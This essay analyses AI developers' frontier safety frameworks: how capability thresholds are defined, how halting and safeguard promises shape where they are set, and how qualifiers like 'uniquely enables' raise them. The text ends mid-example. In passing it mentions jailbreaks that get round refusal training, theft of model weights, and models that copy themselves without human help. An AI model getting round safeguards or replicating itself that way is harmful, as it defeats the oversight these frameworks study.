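# How halting rules affect where AI developers set their danger thresholds

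## Capability thresholds and what developers promise to do when one is crossed

A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI developer publishes for finding and handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have one. Most of these frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has promised to respond in some way. One example is being able to coach a beginner through making a biological weapon. The frameworks tend to cover the same few dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that automate AI research and so speed up progress on everything else.

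When a model crosses a halting threshold, its developer promises to stop developing it, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. If the model instead crosses a safeguard threshold, the developer promises to add protections, and may continue developing the model or release it once they are in place.

### The if-then form

Each threshold comes with a conditional promise. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the general form: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them in place.

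The primer's worked example is more concrete than most real frameworks. The capability is advising a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months, well enough to give them a substantial chance (say above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model can do that, the developer shouldn't release it until even a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. The developer shouldn't even store the model until terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

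Before a developer responds to a dangerous capability, it has to test the model and judge whether the threshold has been crossed. The ideal test would give talented non-experts basic laboratory equipment and the model, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and compare how often each group builds the weapon. The difference is the model's uplift, meaning how much it improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers approximate it. They can set participants laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert advise participants by chat to learn which steps people most need help with. The most common method in 2024 was much cruder, a set of biology and chemistry questions that are strictly easier than advising a weapon-maker. A model that does badly on these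 questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but doing well is little evidence either way.

The developer has to judge formally whether the model has crossed the threshold, which is called making a determination. Test scores alone don't settle this, because a model can look weak if the testers prompted it poorly, or strong if it had memorised similar problems. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the large US developers belong to, lists how to make this determination among its open questions.

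Developers can allow for this uncertainty by building in a buffer. In its first policy, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at a slightly lower capability than the one it was worried about. It planned to run them at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. This is a modest form of early warning, which means setting a trigger far enough below the dangerous capability to leave time to prepare a response.

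Measuring uplift also requires a baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk. Amazon compares the model with whatever public research and tools exist, and Meta looks for outcomes that nothing else, including other companies' models, already makes possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the drawbacks of each choice. A fixed baseline is clear, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it. A moving baseline permits "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large. It also means that a threshold can become harder to cross as competitors' models improve, even if its wording stays the same.

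### Where the form came from

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted such policies to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It hoped they would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found something dangerous. METR pointed out that this depends on the tests being accurate.

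OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed each of them to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated). METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published other kinds of documents.

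California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to proceeding with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with both, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

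### What changes at the threshold

When a model is below a threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question (an inability argument). The evidence is a list of tests that the model failed, and the developer does not have to show how well it protects the model.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must either stop or argue that its safeguards suffice. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do, restricting access and protecting the weights. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Google's 2025 framework calls for a safety case at each threshold a model reaches, and an internal governance body must find it adequate before external release.

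Showing that safeguards prevent misuse is much harder than showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open research problem, because users kept finding prompts ("jailbreaks") that got around the training. Anyone who obtained the model's weights could also undo the training. Anthropic's standard for releasing a model above its first weapons threshold required the company to map the ways an adversary could misuse the model, layer several defences, have testers try and fail to get consistent help, find and fix new attacks quickly, and say in advance what evidence would show that the defences were working. A higher threshold therefore lets a developer rely for longer on the easier argument that its model lacks the capability.

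### Four responses

People often describe what happens next as the developer "stopping", but that word can cover four quite different promises:

- Stop for good. The developer abandons the model or the line of development.
- Stop until safeguards exist. Development pauses and resumes when protection is adequate.
- Develop but do not release. Work continues inside the company, usually under tighter security.
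- Release with safeguards. The model goes out once the developer judges the protection sufficient.

Almost nobody promises to stop permanently. METR came close in 2023, when it suggested an "indefinite pause" for a model that could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and quickly lead there. But this pause would end once protective measures had progressed enough. The UK and Republic of Korea governments obtained a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", but only if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

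Most developers that have published halting conditions promise to stop until safeguards exist. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks as of December 2025, and in five of those eight the clause it quotes contains the word "until". Microsoft would pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Meta would not develop a model past its critical threshold until it had identified adequate mitigations. Anthropic would pause training until its security standard was in place, and Magic, a coding-model company, until it had mitigated or contained the dangerous capability. OpenAI undertook to halt further development at its Critical level until it had *specified* safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, that clause would let OpenAI end the halt by writing the standard, although a separate clause does require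 safeguards during development.

The other three commitments are looser. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, would pause development if it could not reach the necessary level of security. NVIDIA mentions mechanisms to pause "when necessary" without elaborating. Google DeepMind gives examples of when further development is acceptable, which only implies that it would otherwise halt.

An unreleased model is still dangerous if its weights can be stolen, so withholding release doesn't always prevent misuse. This is why Anthropic and G42 tied their pauses in development to security in particular, and dealt with weak safeguards against user misuse by restricting or withdrawing the product.

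Nine of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting deployment. Meta continues developing a model that reaches its "high" threshold but keeps it in-house while trying to reduce the risk to moderate. Amazon promises to withhold release until it has adequate safeguards, but has no clause on halting development. In practice, a promise not to release a model often means releasing it later with safeguards. OpenAI, for example, withholds a model that reaches its High level while it builds protections, then releases it.

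### Thresholds for capability and thresholds for going ahead

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. A threshold for acceptable training or deployment applies later, and sets the standard for whether the developer can safely train the model further, or release it, with the safeguards it has by then. A developer whose model crosses an enabling threshold must examine it more closely, but has to hold back further training or release only if the model doesn't meet the standard for acceptable training or deployment.

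Frameworks differ in whether a threshold depends only on a model's capabilities or also on its safeguards. OpenAI bases its threshold on capability, and halts development of a model with Critical abilities unless a Critical safeguard standard exists. Meta's critical threshold applies if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company cannot mitigate that risk in the planned release. A model with the same dangerous abilities and good safeguards would therefore not cross Meta's threshold. A comparison of how early two companies would stop means very little unless it accounts for which kind of threshold each one uses.

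### Who writes the threshold and who decides

Developers usually set their own thresholds. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but the final definition is still theirs. California's law likewise refers to the developer's own thresholds.

Developers also make the determination mostly internally. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers and Amazon to senior leadership. OpenAI said it would bring in independent evaluators if it thought a release warranted deeper testing and they were available. Anthropic planned a roughly annual outside review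 of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its judgements were right.

Developers can also change their rules. G42 plans to define a more advanced threshold whenever a model reaches the existing one, and Magic reserves the right to raise its testing threshold with its board's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival reached the same capability without comparable protection, provided they stayed stricter than the rival. METR had recommended some such flexibility from the start so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones, but it wanted any company using it to admit openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

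### The claim

The company that would bear the cost of a halt decides where the halt begins. One argument is that developers who promise to stop development when a threshold is crossed set it at a narrow, near-catastrophic point, because stopping costs them so much, and that developers who promise added safeguards can set it much earlier.

OpenAI's two levels are weak evidence that developers set a threshold higher when crossing it requires a halt. High, which requires safeguards, covers capabilities that significantly increase existing risks. Critical, which requires a halt, starts at a qualitatively new threat "with no ready precedent". But any sensible scale would reserve its most severe response for the greatest danger, whatever the developer's motives.

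If the argument is right, the people who write these rules have to choose between a firm consequence that begins late, when little time may remain to prepare, and an early warning with a consequence mild enough for developers to accept.

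## Why a costlier response leads to a later threshold

The argument rests on four premises:

- Developers write their own thresholds.
- Halting costs a developer more than adding safeguards.
- People want stronger evidence, or graver harm, before they accept a larger cost.
- Developers write that demand into the wording of the threshold.

If all four premises are true, a promise to halt leads to a later threshold even when the danger is the same. Each premise is plausible but faces a serious objection.

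### Do the premises hold?

Developers set their own thresholds today, but that could change, because regulators set the limits in other dangerous industries. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite US aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk from AI is too much. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a more drastic change, in which a single government project builds the most advanced AI. That project could set one list of "pause thresholds" without worrying that competition between companies would make them ineffective. Either change would affect whose costs count, but a regulator or government would still have to weigh the cost of a halt when deciding where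 to put the threshold.

Halting usually costs more than adding safeguards, because a developer that halts loses ground to its rivals. But safeguards also have costs. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who led that year's rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes the work behind the company's defences against jailbreaks. Staff had to build classifiers into the product to detect and block dangerous exchanges, keep the classifiers cheap to run, deal with complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers to exempt.

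At the highest levels of danger, safeguards can be as burdensome as a halt. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next set of thresholds within two years. Karnofsky understood those thresholds to require protecting the model weights from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar. A safeguard threshold that requires this much protection is in practice a halting threshold.

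There is good evidence that people raise their standard of proof when the consequence is harsher. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. England abolished the death penalty for some offences but not others, so they could compare how conviction rates changed in each group. They also compared conviction rates before and after the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to America. Juries convicted more often after both changes, by 22 percentage points after abolition and about 5 after the shipments stopped, according to the American Economic Association's research summary, *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). Conviction rates also stayed higher in later years. The abolition result is more convincing, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate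 the effect of ending the shipments from the war's other effects.

Doctors behave in a similar way. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians written cases. They randomly varied the probability that the patient was ill, and asked each clinician whether to rule the disease out, order tests, or treat it as confirmed. When the case suggested a heart attack or a related emergency, the American doctors started testing at a probability of 3.8 percent, but only treated the patient as a confirmed case at 76 percent. (The journal later published a correction to the article.)

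Jurors and doctors decide about a real person in front of them, whereas a developer writes its threshold long before any model reaches it. A halt is still hypothetical then, so it is easy to promise. A developer might even promise an early halt because it gets credit for the promise now and expects to have to keep it only much later, if ever. Karnofsky's account partly supports this objection. He had expected companies to push back on requirements they couldn't meet, but Anthropic adopted some that he later judged to be nowhere near achievable.

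A developer could also dread a halt without letting that affect how it words its threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes choosing thresholds by threat modelling, or working out how someone could use a model to cause harm. The threshold is the level at which access to the model would significantly increase a person's ability to cause severe harm compared with existing tools. The cost of the response isn't a factor in this method, so two developers using it should choose the same threshold for the same danger even if they had promised different responses. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that thresholds could even be too strict, because companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that was.

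I think threat modelling limits the influence of cost on where a threshold is set but doesn't remove it. Someone has to decide what counts as "significantly" and "severe", and that person knows what the company has promised to do when a model crosses the threshold.

### The cost-loss rule

Even someone completely honest should wait for a higher probability of harm before taking a more expensive precaution. Weather forecasters use a rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain to users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in *Decisions, decisions…!*. Suppose someone will lose L if bad weather comes, and can avoid the loss by paying C. If the probability of bad weather is p, the expected loss is p × L, so they should pay whenever p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, they should take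 it whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

Many precautions remove only part of the risk. The more general rule is to act when the probability multiplied by the loss avoided exceeds the cost of acting. If r is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, it is worth taking when

p > C / (r × L)

The value on the right is the break-even probability. A higher cost raises it, and a larger loss or a more effective precaution lowers it.

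Developers define their thresholds as capabilities rather than probabilities, so this rule applies only indirectly. A more capable model is more likely to cause the loss, so a higher break-even probability corresponds to a more extreme capability. Koessler and colleagues recommend making that link explicit. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could cause harm to find the capability at which the risk becomes too high.

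### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. I chose them to make the arithmetic easy, and they aren't estimates of any real risk.

Suppose a dangerous model could cause a loss of 1,000 units. Halting costs 100 units and removes all the risk. Safeguards cost 4 units and remove 80 percent of it.

- If halting is the only option, the developer should halt when p × 1,000 is greater than 100, which means a probability above 0.10.
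- If safeguards are the only option, they avoid a loss of 800. The developer should add them when p × 800 is greater than 4, which means a probability above 0.005.

The halting figure is twenty times the safeguard figure, or a little over four doublings. If the risk doubles every four months as models improve, the developer would add safeguards about 17 months before it would halt. This gap follows from the costs alone and doesn't require bad faith.

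Several frameworks, including OpenAI's, contain both responses. When both are available, the developer still adds safeguards at 0.005, but the right threshold for halting moves because the developer now compares halting with continuing under safeguards instead of with doing nothing. Safeguards cost 4 and leave a fifth of the risk, so continuing under them has an expected cost of 4 + 200p. A halt costs 100 whatever the probability, so it is cheaper only when the probability is above 0.48.

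If halting were its only possible response, the developer would halt at a probability of 0.10. With safeguards available, it continues past that point, because safeguards have a total expected cost of 24 there and a halt costs 100. Graded responses therefore bring the first response forward by 17 months but delay the halt by about nine. During those nine months, the expected loss that remains under the safeguards grows from 20 to 96.

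The best time to halt depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they remove only half of the risk, halting is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.19. A developer that believed its safeguards removed 80 percent of the risk, when they removed half, would halt about five months too late.

Doctors have used a rule with two thresholds for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived one probability of disease at which a doctor should start testing and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without further tests. This matches what Ebell and colleagues found, because treatment is a more serious step than testing. American doctors started testing for influenza at a probability of 4.5 percent and treating it at 55 percent, and the gap was wider for heart emergencies.

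People who issue weather warnings face a similar choice. In *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues worked out how to choose between green, yellow, amber and red warnings by minimising the expected loss. They point out that having more actions to choose from is a good way to make a well-designed rule more useful.

### Changing the assumptions

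The break-even probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows five versions of the example, each changing one assumption from the first row.

| Assumption | Safeguards, if they are the only option | Halt, if it is the only option | Halt, if both are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Developer counts a tenth of the loss | 0.05 | 1.0 (never) | never |
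| Rivals continue, and half the risk comes from them | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Halt is short and costs 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Safeguards cost 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A developer that counts only a tenth of the loss never halts, because even if catastrophe were certain, its share of the loss would be 100, which is no more than the cost of halting. It does add safeguards, but at a threshold of 0.05, which it reaches about 13 months later than a developer that counted the whole loss would act. A milder response therefore ensures that the developer eventually does something, but doesn't correct for ignoring other people's losses.

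If rivals continue, a halt by one developer removes half of the risk, and its break-even probability doubles to 0.20. The developer's safeguards also lose value, since a malicious user can go to a rival's model. The gap between the two responses is still 17 months. But if the developer can choose either response, a halt is worthwhile only when catastrophe is almost certain.

The last two rows show that the threshold depends on the cost of the response, not on whether it is a halt. A short halt that costs 5 is worth making as early as the safeguards are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a real example, Magic's promise to halt further development if its models exceed certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. That halt need last only until the tests are finished. Safeguards that cost 80 are not worth adding until 0.10,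 when a full halt is also worthwhile. The security that Karnofsky thought would amount to a pause would be an example of such safeguards.

All these calculations assume that the developer knows the probability, which it doesn't. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. He expects this period to last a long time. The cost-loss rule often requires action in this zone. A developer that halts at a probability of 0.10 should expect nine out of ten such halts to turn out unnecessary.

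Karnofsky worries that outsiders would see a lone halt on uncertain evidence as crying wolf. Economou and colleagues report the same fear among people who issue hazard warnings, although they also cite an argument that false alarms don't damage trust if people understand the reasons for them. If false alarms do damage trust, each halt has an extra cost that the example leaves out, and the threshold should be later still.

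### When a late threshold is a distortion

A late halting threshold can be proportionate if halting is very costly. It is distorted if the developer undercounted other people's losses, or if its dislike of halting affected its estimate of the risk. Outsiders see only the threshold, so they can't easily tell whether it is proportionate or distorted.

An unbiased comparison of costs and benefits may still be too lenient, because some industries deliberately favour safety. Koessler and colleagues describe the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, the developer in the example would have to halt at 0.01 instead of 0.10. Many industries also set a limit above which a risk is unacceptable,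 whatever it would cost to reduce. Critics say the British principle is vague and can stifle innovation.

Competition makes the question harder, because a lone halt might achieve very little. Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2026), agree that this is a problem, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and could have prompted others to act. If a halt persuaded every rival to stop, it would again remove all the risk, and the break-even probability would return to 0.10. This disagreement is mostly about how other companies and governments would react, so knowing the developer's own costs wouldn't settle it.

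Research on juries also helps show where cost has a legitimate role. Bindler points out that jurors are supposed to decide whether the facts prove guilt, and that the punishment isn't one of those facts. On this view, a juror who acquits a guilty defendant to spare him from hanging has made a mistake. But Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, notes that under decision theory it is rational to let the likely punishment influence a verdict, and that several legal scholars think jurors should be told the likely punishment.

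A verdict combines a finding about what happened with a decision about what to do, but a frontier safety framework can separate the two. A developer can reasonably consider the cost of a halt when it writes the threshold, because it is deciding which capabilities justify which responses. That cost has no bearing on what a model can do, which is what the developer is finding out when it makes a determination.

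### Where cost can act

Cost can influence a developer when it drafts the threshold, when it makes the determination, and when it considers revising the rule.

When drafting a threshold, the developer can narrow what counts as crossing it by choosing a graver harm, a more capable kind of attacker, or a qualifier such as "uniquely". Anyone can read the resulting wording, so this is the easiest kind of influence to look for. The most informative comparison is between thresholds that cover the same danger but have different responses.

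The developer can demand more evidence before it accepts that a model has crossed the threshold, or it can interpret ambiguous tests in the model's favour. Koessler and colleagues expect fixed limits on risk to make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable, but also to give it more reason to estimate the risk as low in the first place. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, where declaring that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have required a pause, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

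Escape clauses don't solve this problem. Williams and Freund point out that if a developer may continue when its model adds little to the risk rivals already create, it has an incentive to conclude that its model adds little. Outsiders will also struggle to detect this kind of influence, because most of the evidence and discussion stays inside the company.

The developer can also change the rule once a halt becomes likely, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. A reader replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky answers that he always expected the policy to change substantially. He also doubts that any leading AI company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy.

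A developer keeps such a promise because breaking it would have consequences, such as lost trust or new regulation. In the worked example, suppose the developer has promised to halt at a probability of 0.10 but counts only a tenth of the loss. Halting would bring a loss of 100 but spare it an expected loss of 10, so it will keep the promise only if breaking it would bring a loss of more than 90. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation, although they already thought an actual pause unlikely.

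A developer that ignores the cost of halting when it drafts a threshold will still face that cost later. If it sets an early halting threshold, it will have more reason to find that its models haven't crossed the threshold, or to rewrite the threshold when they do. It could therefore end up halting no sooner than a developer with a late threshold, and a comparison of their published frameworks would miss this.

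## What "uniquely enables", "end-to-end" and "without human intervention" require

A qualifier such as "uniquely" can raise a threshold considerably, because it can exclude a model that does almost everything else the threshold describes. Meta and OpenAI both used strong qualifiers at the levels where they promised to stop development. The meaning of those words determines how dangerous a model could become before either company had to stop.

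### "Uniquely enables"

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework (2025), published that February, set three levels of risk: Moderate, High and Critical. Meta promised to stop development only at the Critical level, which a model reached if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. A threat scenario describes how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to carry out complex chemical and biological work. In another, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and steals the company's secrets, quickly or for much less than the black-market price.

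In an appendix, Meta describes a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and calls a model Critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Applying this test means judging whether the scenario would still happen if the model did not exist and everything else stayed the same.

The test has a strange result when two rivals have equally capable models. Suppose companies A and B each release a model that would let a small group carry out one of the scenarios. If either model were unavailable, the group would use the other, so neither is Critical, even though the scenario would be impossible without at least one of them. Courts have the same difficulty when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone.

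The order of events also matters. If A finishes its model before B has released anything, A's model is unique and A has to stop. If B then releases an equally capable model, A's model is no longer unique and A can resume, even if B was careless in releasing its model.

Meta may not have intended this. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, found the text unclear on whether a model would still count as unique if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. In the appendix, Meta measures uplift against a control group that already has "existing AI models", which suggests that a model isn't unique if a rival can do the same. But one passage makes sense only if "uniquely enables" has a weaker meaning. Meta reasons that if its model doesn't uniquely enable an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, that part is still a barrier, so nobody can use the model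 to cause the catastrophe. This is false if two rival models are equally capable, because neither is unique but either would get an attacker past the barrier. The reasoning works if the phrase means only that the model makes the scenario possible.

Read literally, "uniquely enables" can also cover models that seem far from catastrophic. All three of Meta's cyber scenarios include a limit on cost or time, such as running a large fraud operation for much less than black-market services cost. Criminals already run these frauds, so a model that only made them cheaper could bring the cost under the limit. That model would uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta would have to stop developing it. Meta presumably meant such a model to count as High, its level for models that give significant uplift without making any scenario possible. But when a scenario includes a cost limit, making an attack cheaper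 is hard to distinguish from making the scenario possible.

The other half of the definition depends on Meta's planned deployment, so Meta could often avoid a halt by choosing a narrower one. For example, it could offer a model only inside its own products, with filters and monitoring, instead of publishing the weights. This is reasonable up to a point, since the danger depends on who can use the model and how.

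### Which outcomes are in scope

Meta covered only outcomes that met four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and describe at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: people can't currently bring about the outcome with existing tools at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost.
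- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

These four criteria apply to outcomes, while "uniquely enables" applies to models. If an outcome fails any of the four, Meta has no threshold for it, however capable its models become. A repairable harm that builds up over years would fail the last criterion, and a real danger that nobody can simulate yet would fail the first. Meta's 2025 list contained only cyberattacks, fraud, and chemical and biological weapons. The Center for AI Policy objected that the list dealt only with misuse and ignored catastrophic risks from AI agents.

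A competitor's release could also weaken Meta's obligations through the "net new" criterion. If the released model makes an outcome achievable, Meta could decide that the outcome is no longer net new and remove it from the framework. Meta said that it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adopted a similar list, which OpenAI said was partly informed by Meta's. OpenAI added that a capability must be measurable, and defined a net new outcome as one that people couldn't achieve with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, "without access to frontier AI". An outcome can therefore still count as net new if a rival's frontier model already makes it possible.

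OpenAI's new criteria led it to drop some of its existing halting thresholds. The beta version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023) included a Critical level for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit the new criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks, and models that could survive and copy themselves without human help, to a list of research topics. OpenAI now has no halting threshold for any of these.

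### When Meta finds a further barrier

A threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model could enable the scenario while other obstacles remained. Meta planned for this. If a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would take these steps:

1. Pause development and try to reduce the risk to the Moderate level.
2. Look for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe.
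3. If it found any, write new scenarios that cover them, add these to the framework and test the model again.
4. If it found none, keep looking for mitigations and not develop the model further until it had adequate ones.

A model that failed to get past the new barriers could move down to High, where Meta could keep developing it without releasing it. For example, a catastrophe might require an attacker to overcome three barriers, of which Meta's scenario covers only the first. A model that overcomes it triggers a pause. Meta then finds the second barrier, adds a scenario for it, and resumes work on the model. A later version overcomes the second barrier, and Meta finds the third. Each decision to resume is sensible, because the catastrophe isn't possible yet. But a lasting halt begins at the latest possible point, when Meta can't find any remaining barrier.

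The temporary pauses provide some early warning, since each one makes Meta examine what still prevents the catastrophe. Their value depends on how hard Meta looks for mitigations during a pause and on how formidable an obstacle must be to count as a barrier, which Meta didn't define.

### OpenAI's Critical thresholds

OpenAI set Critical thresholds in three areas. Each offers two ways to cross, and either is enough.

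| Area | One way to cross | Another way to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the most serious class of biological agents | With connected tools and equipment, the model takes a regulated or new biological threat through its full engineering or synthesis cycle, without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Without human intervention, a model with tools finds and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened" critical systems in real use | Given only a high-level goal, the model plans new kinds of attack on hardened targets and carries them out end-to-end |
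| AI self-improvement | The model is a superhuman research scientist | The model produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months |

A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A hardened system is one that its owner has strengthened against attack.

Security teams grade flaws by how much damage an attacker could do with them. Taken literally, "all severity levels" excludes a model that finds only the most severe flaws, although such a model is far more dangerous than one that finds only minor ones. OpenAI probably meant a range that extends to the most severe flaws. The company justified the threshold by saying that exploits for all software could let a lone actor cause a catastrophe, so it had very broad ability in mind.

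In 2023 OpenAI required exploits "across all software projects", so a model that failed on one project would have stayed below Critical. The 2025 wording, "many hardened" systems, is easier to satisfy, although OpenAI gives no number for "many". Because the systems must be "hardened", a model that could break into thousands of poorly defended hospitals and water utilities, but not into well-defended systems, wouldn't be Critical. It could still be High, which requires safeguards.

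Under a strict reading of "without human intervention", the threshold excludes a model that finds flaws and writes exploits but gets stuck about once a day and needs a person to restart it. Yet one operator could run hundreds of copies of that model and cause almost as much damage as a fully independent model would. OpenAI doesn't explain whether restarting a program, approving a payment or carrying material between machines counts as intervention.

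Human involvement matters because skilled attackers are scarce, which limits how many attacks happen, and a model that needs no help removes that limit. But a model that needs only a minute of help per attack removes nearly all of it too. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar objection to OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, because models might massively help human attackers before they automate anything. Its author thinks the Critical level "sounds extremely high", but also considers misuse relatively low-stakes when a company can withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light first.

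In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI repeated the cybersecurity wording and said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the threshold. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The expert route to the Critical biological threshold doesn't require the model to work alone, but the threat has to be both new and highly dangerous. In 2023 OpenAI also treated a model as Critical if it gave "anyone" enough help to create a known threat, but it removed that route in 2025. A model that helps people with basic training to create known threats is High, as it was in 2023. A known threat can now make a model Critical only if the model completes the whole cycle itself.

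OpenAI defines **fully automated AI research** by the two routes in the table, so a model can qualify while people still do some of the work. Suppose people do a tenth of the research at their usual speed, and the model does the rest almost instantly. Research would go ten times faster, well past the fivefold speed-up OpenAI requires. If people still did a quarter of the work, research could go at most four times faster, and the model could qualify only by being a superhuman research scientist.

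OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator, and the lag is long. Its example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in four weeks. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made about three such improvements before it could be sure that the model had crossed the threshold by this measure. The superhuman scientist is meant to be the leading indicator, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman".

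### A model that does nine steps out of ten

"End-to-end" means from the first step of a task to the last. A model can make a task far more likely to succeed without doing all of it.

Suppose a novice must succeed at all ten steps of a harmful project. If the steps are independent and the novice has a 0.3 chance at each, the chance of completing the project is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000.

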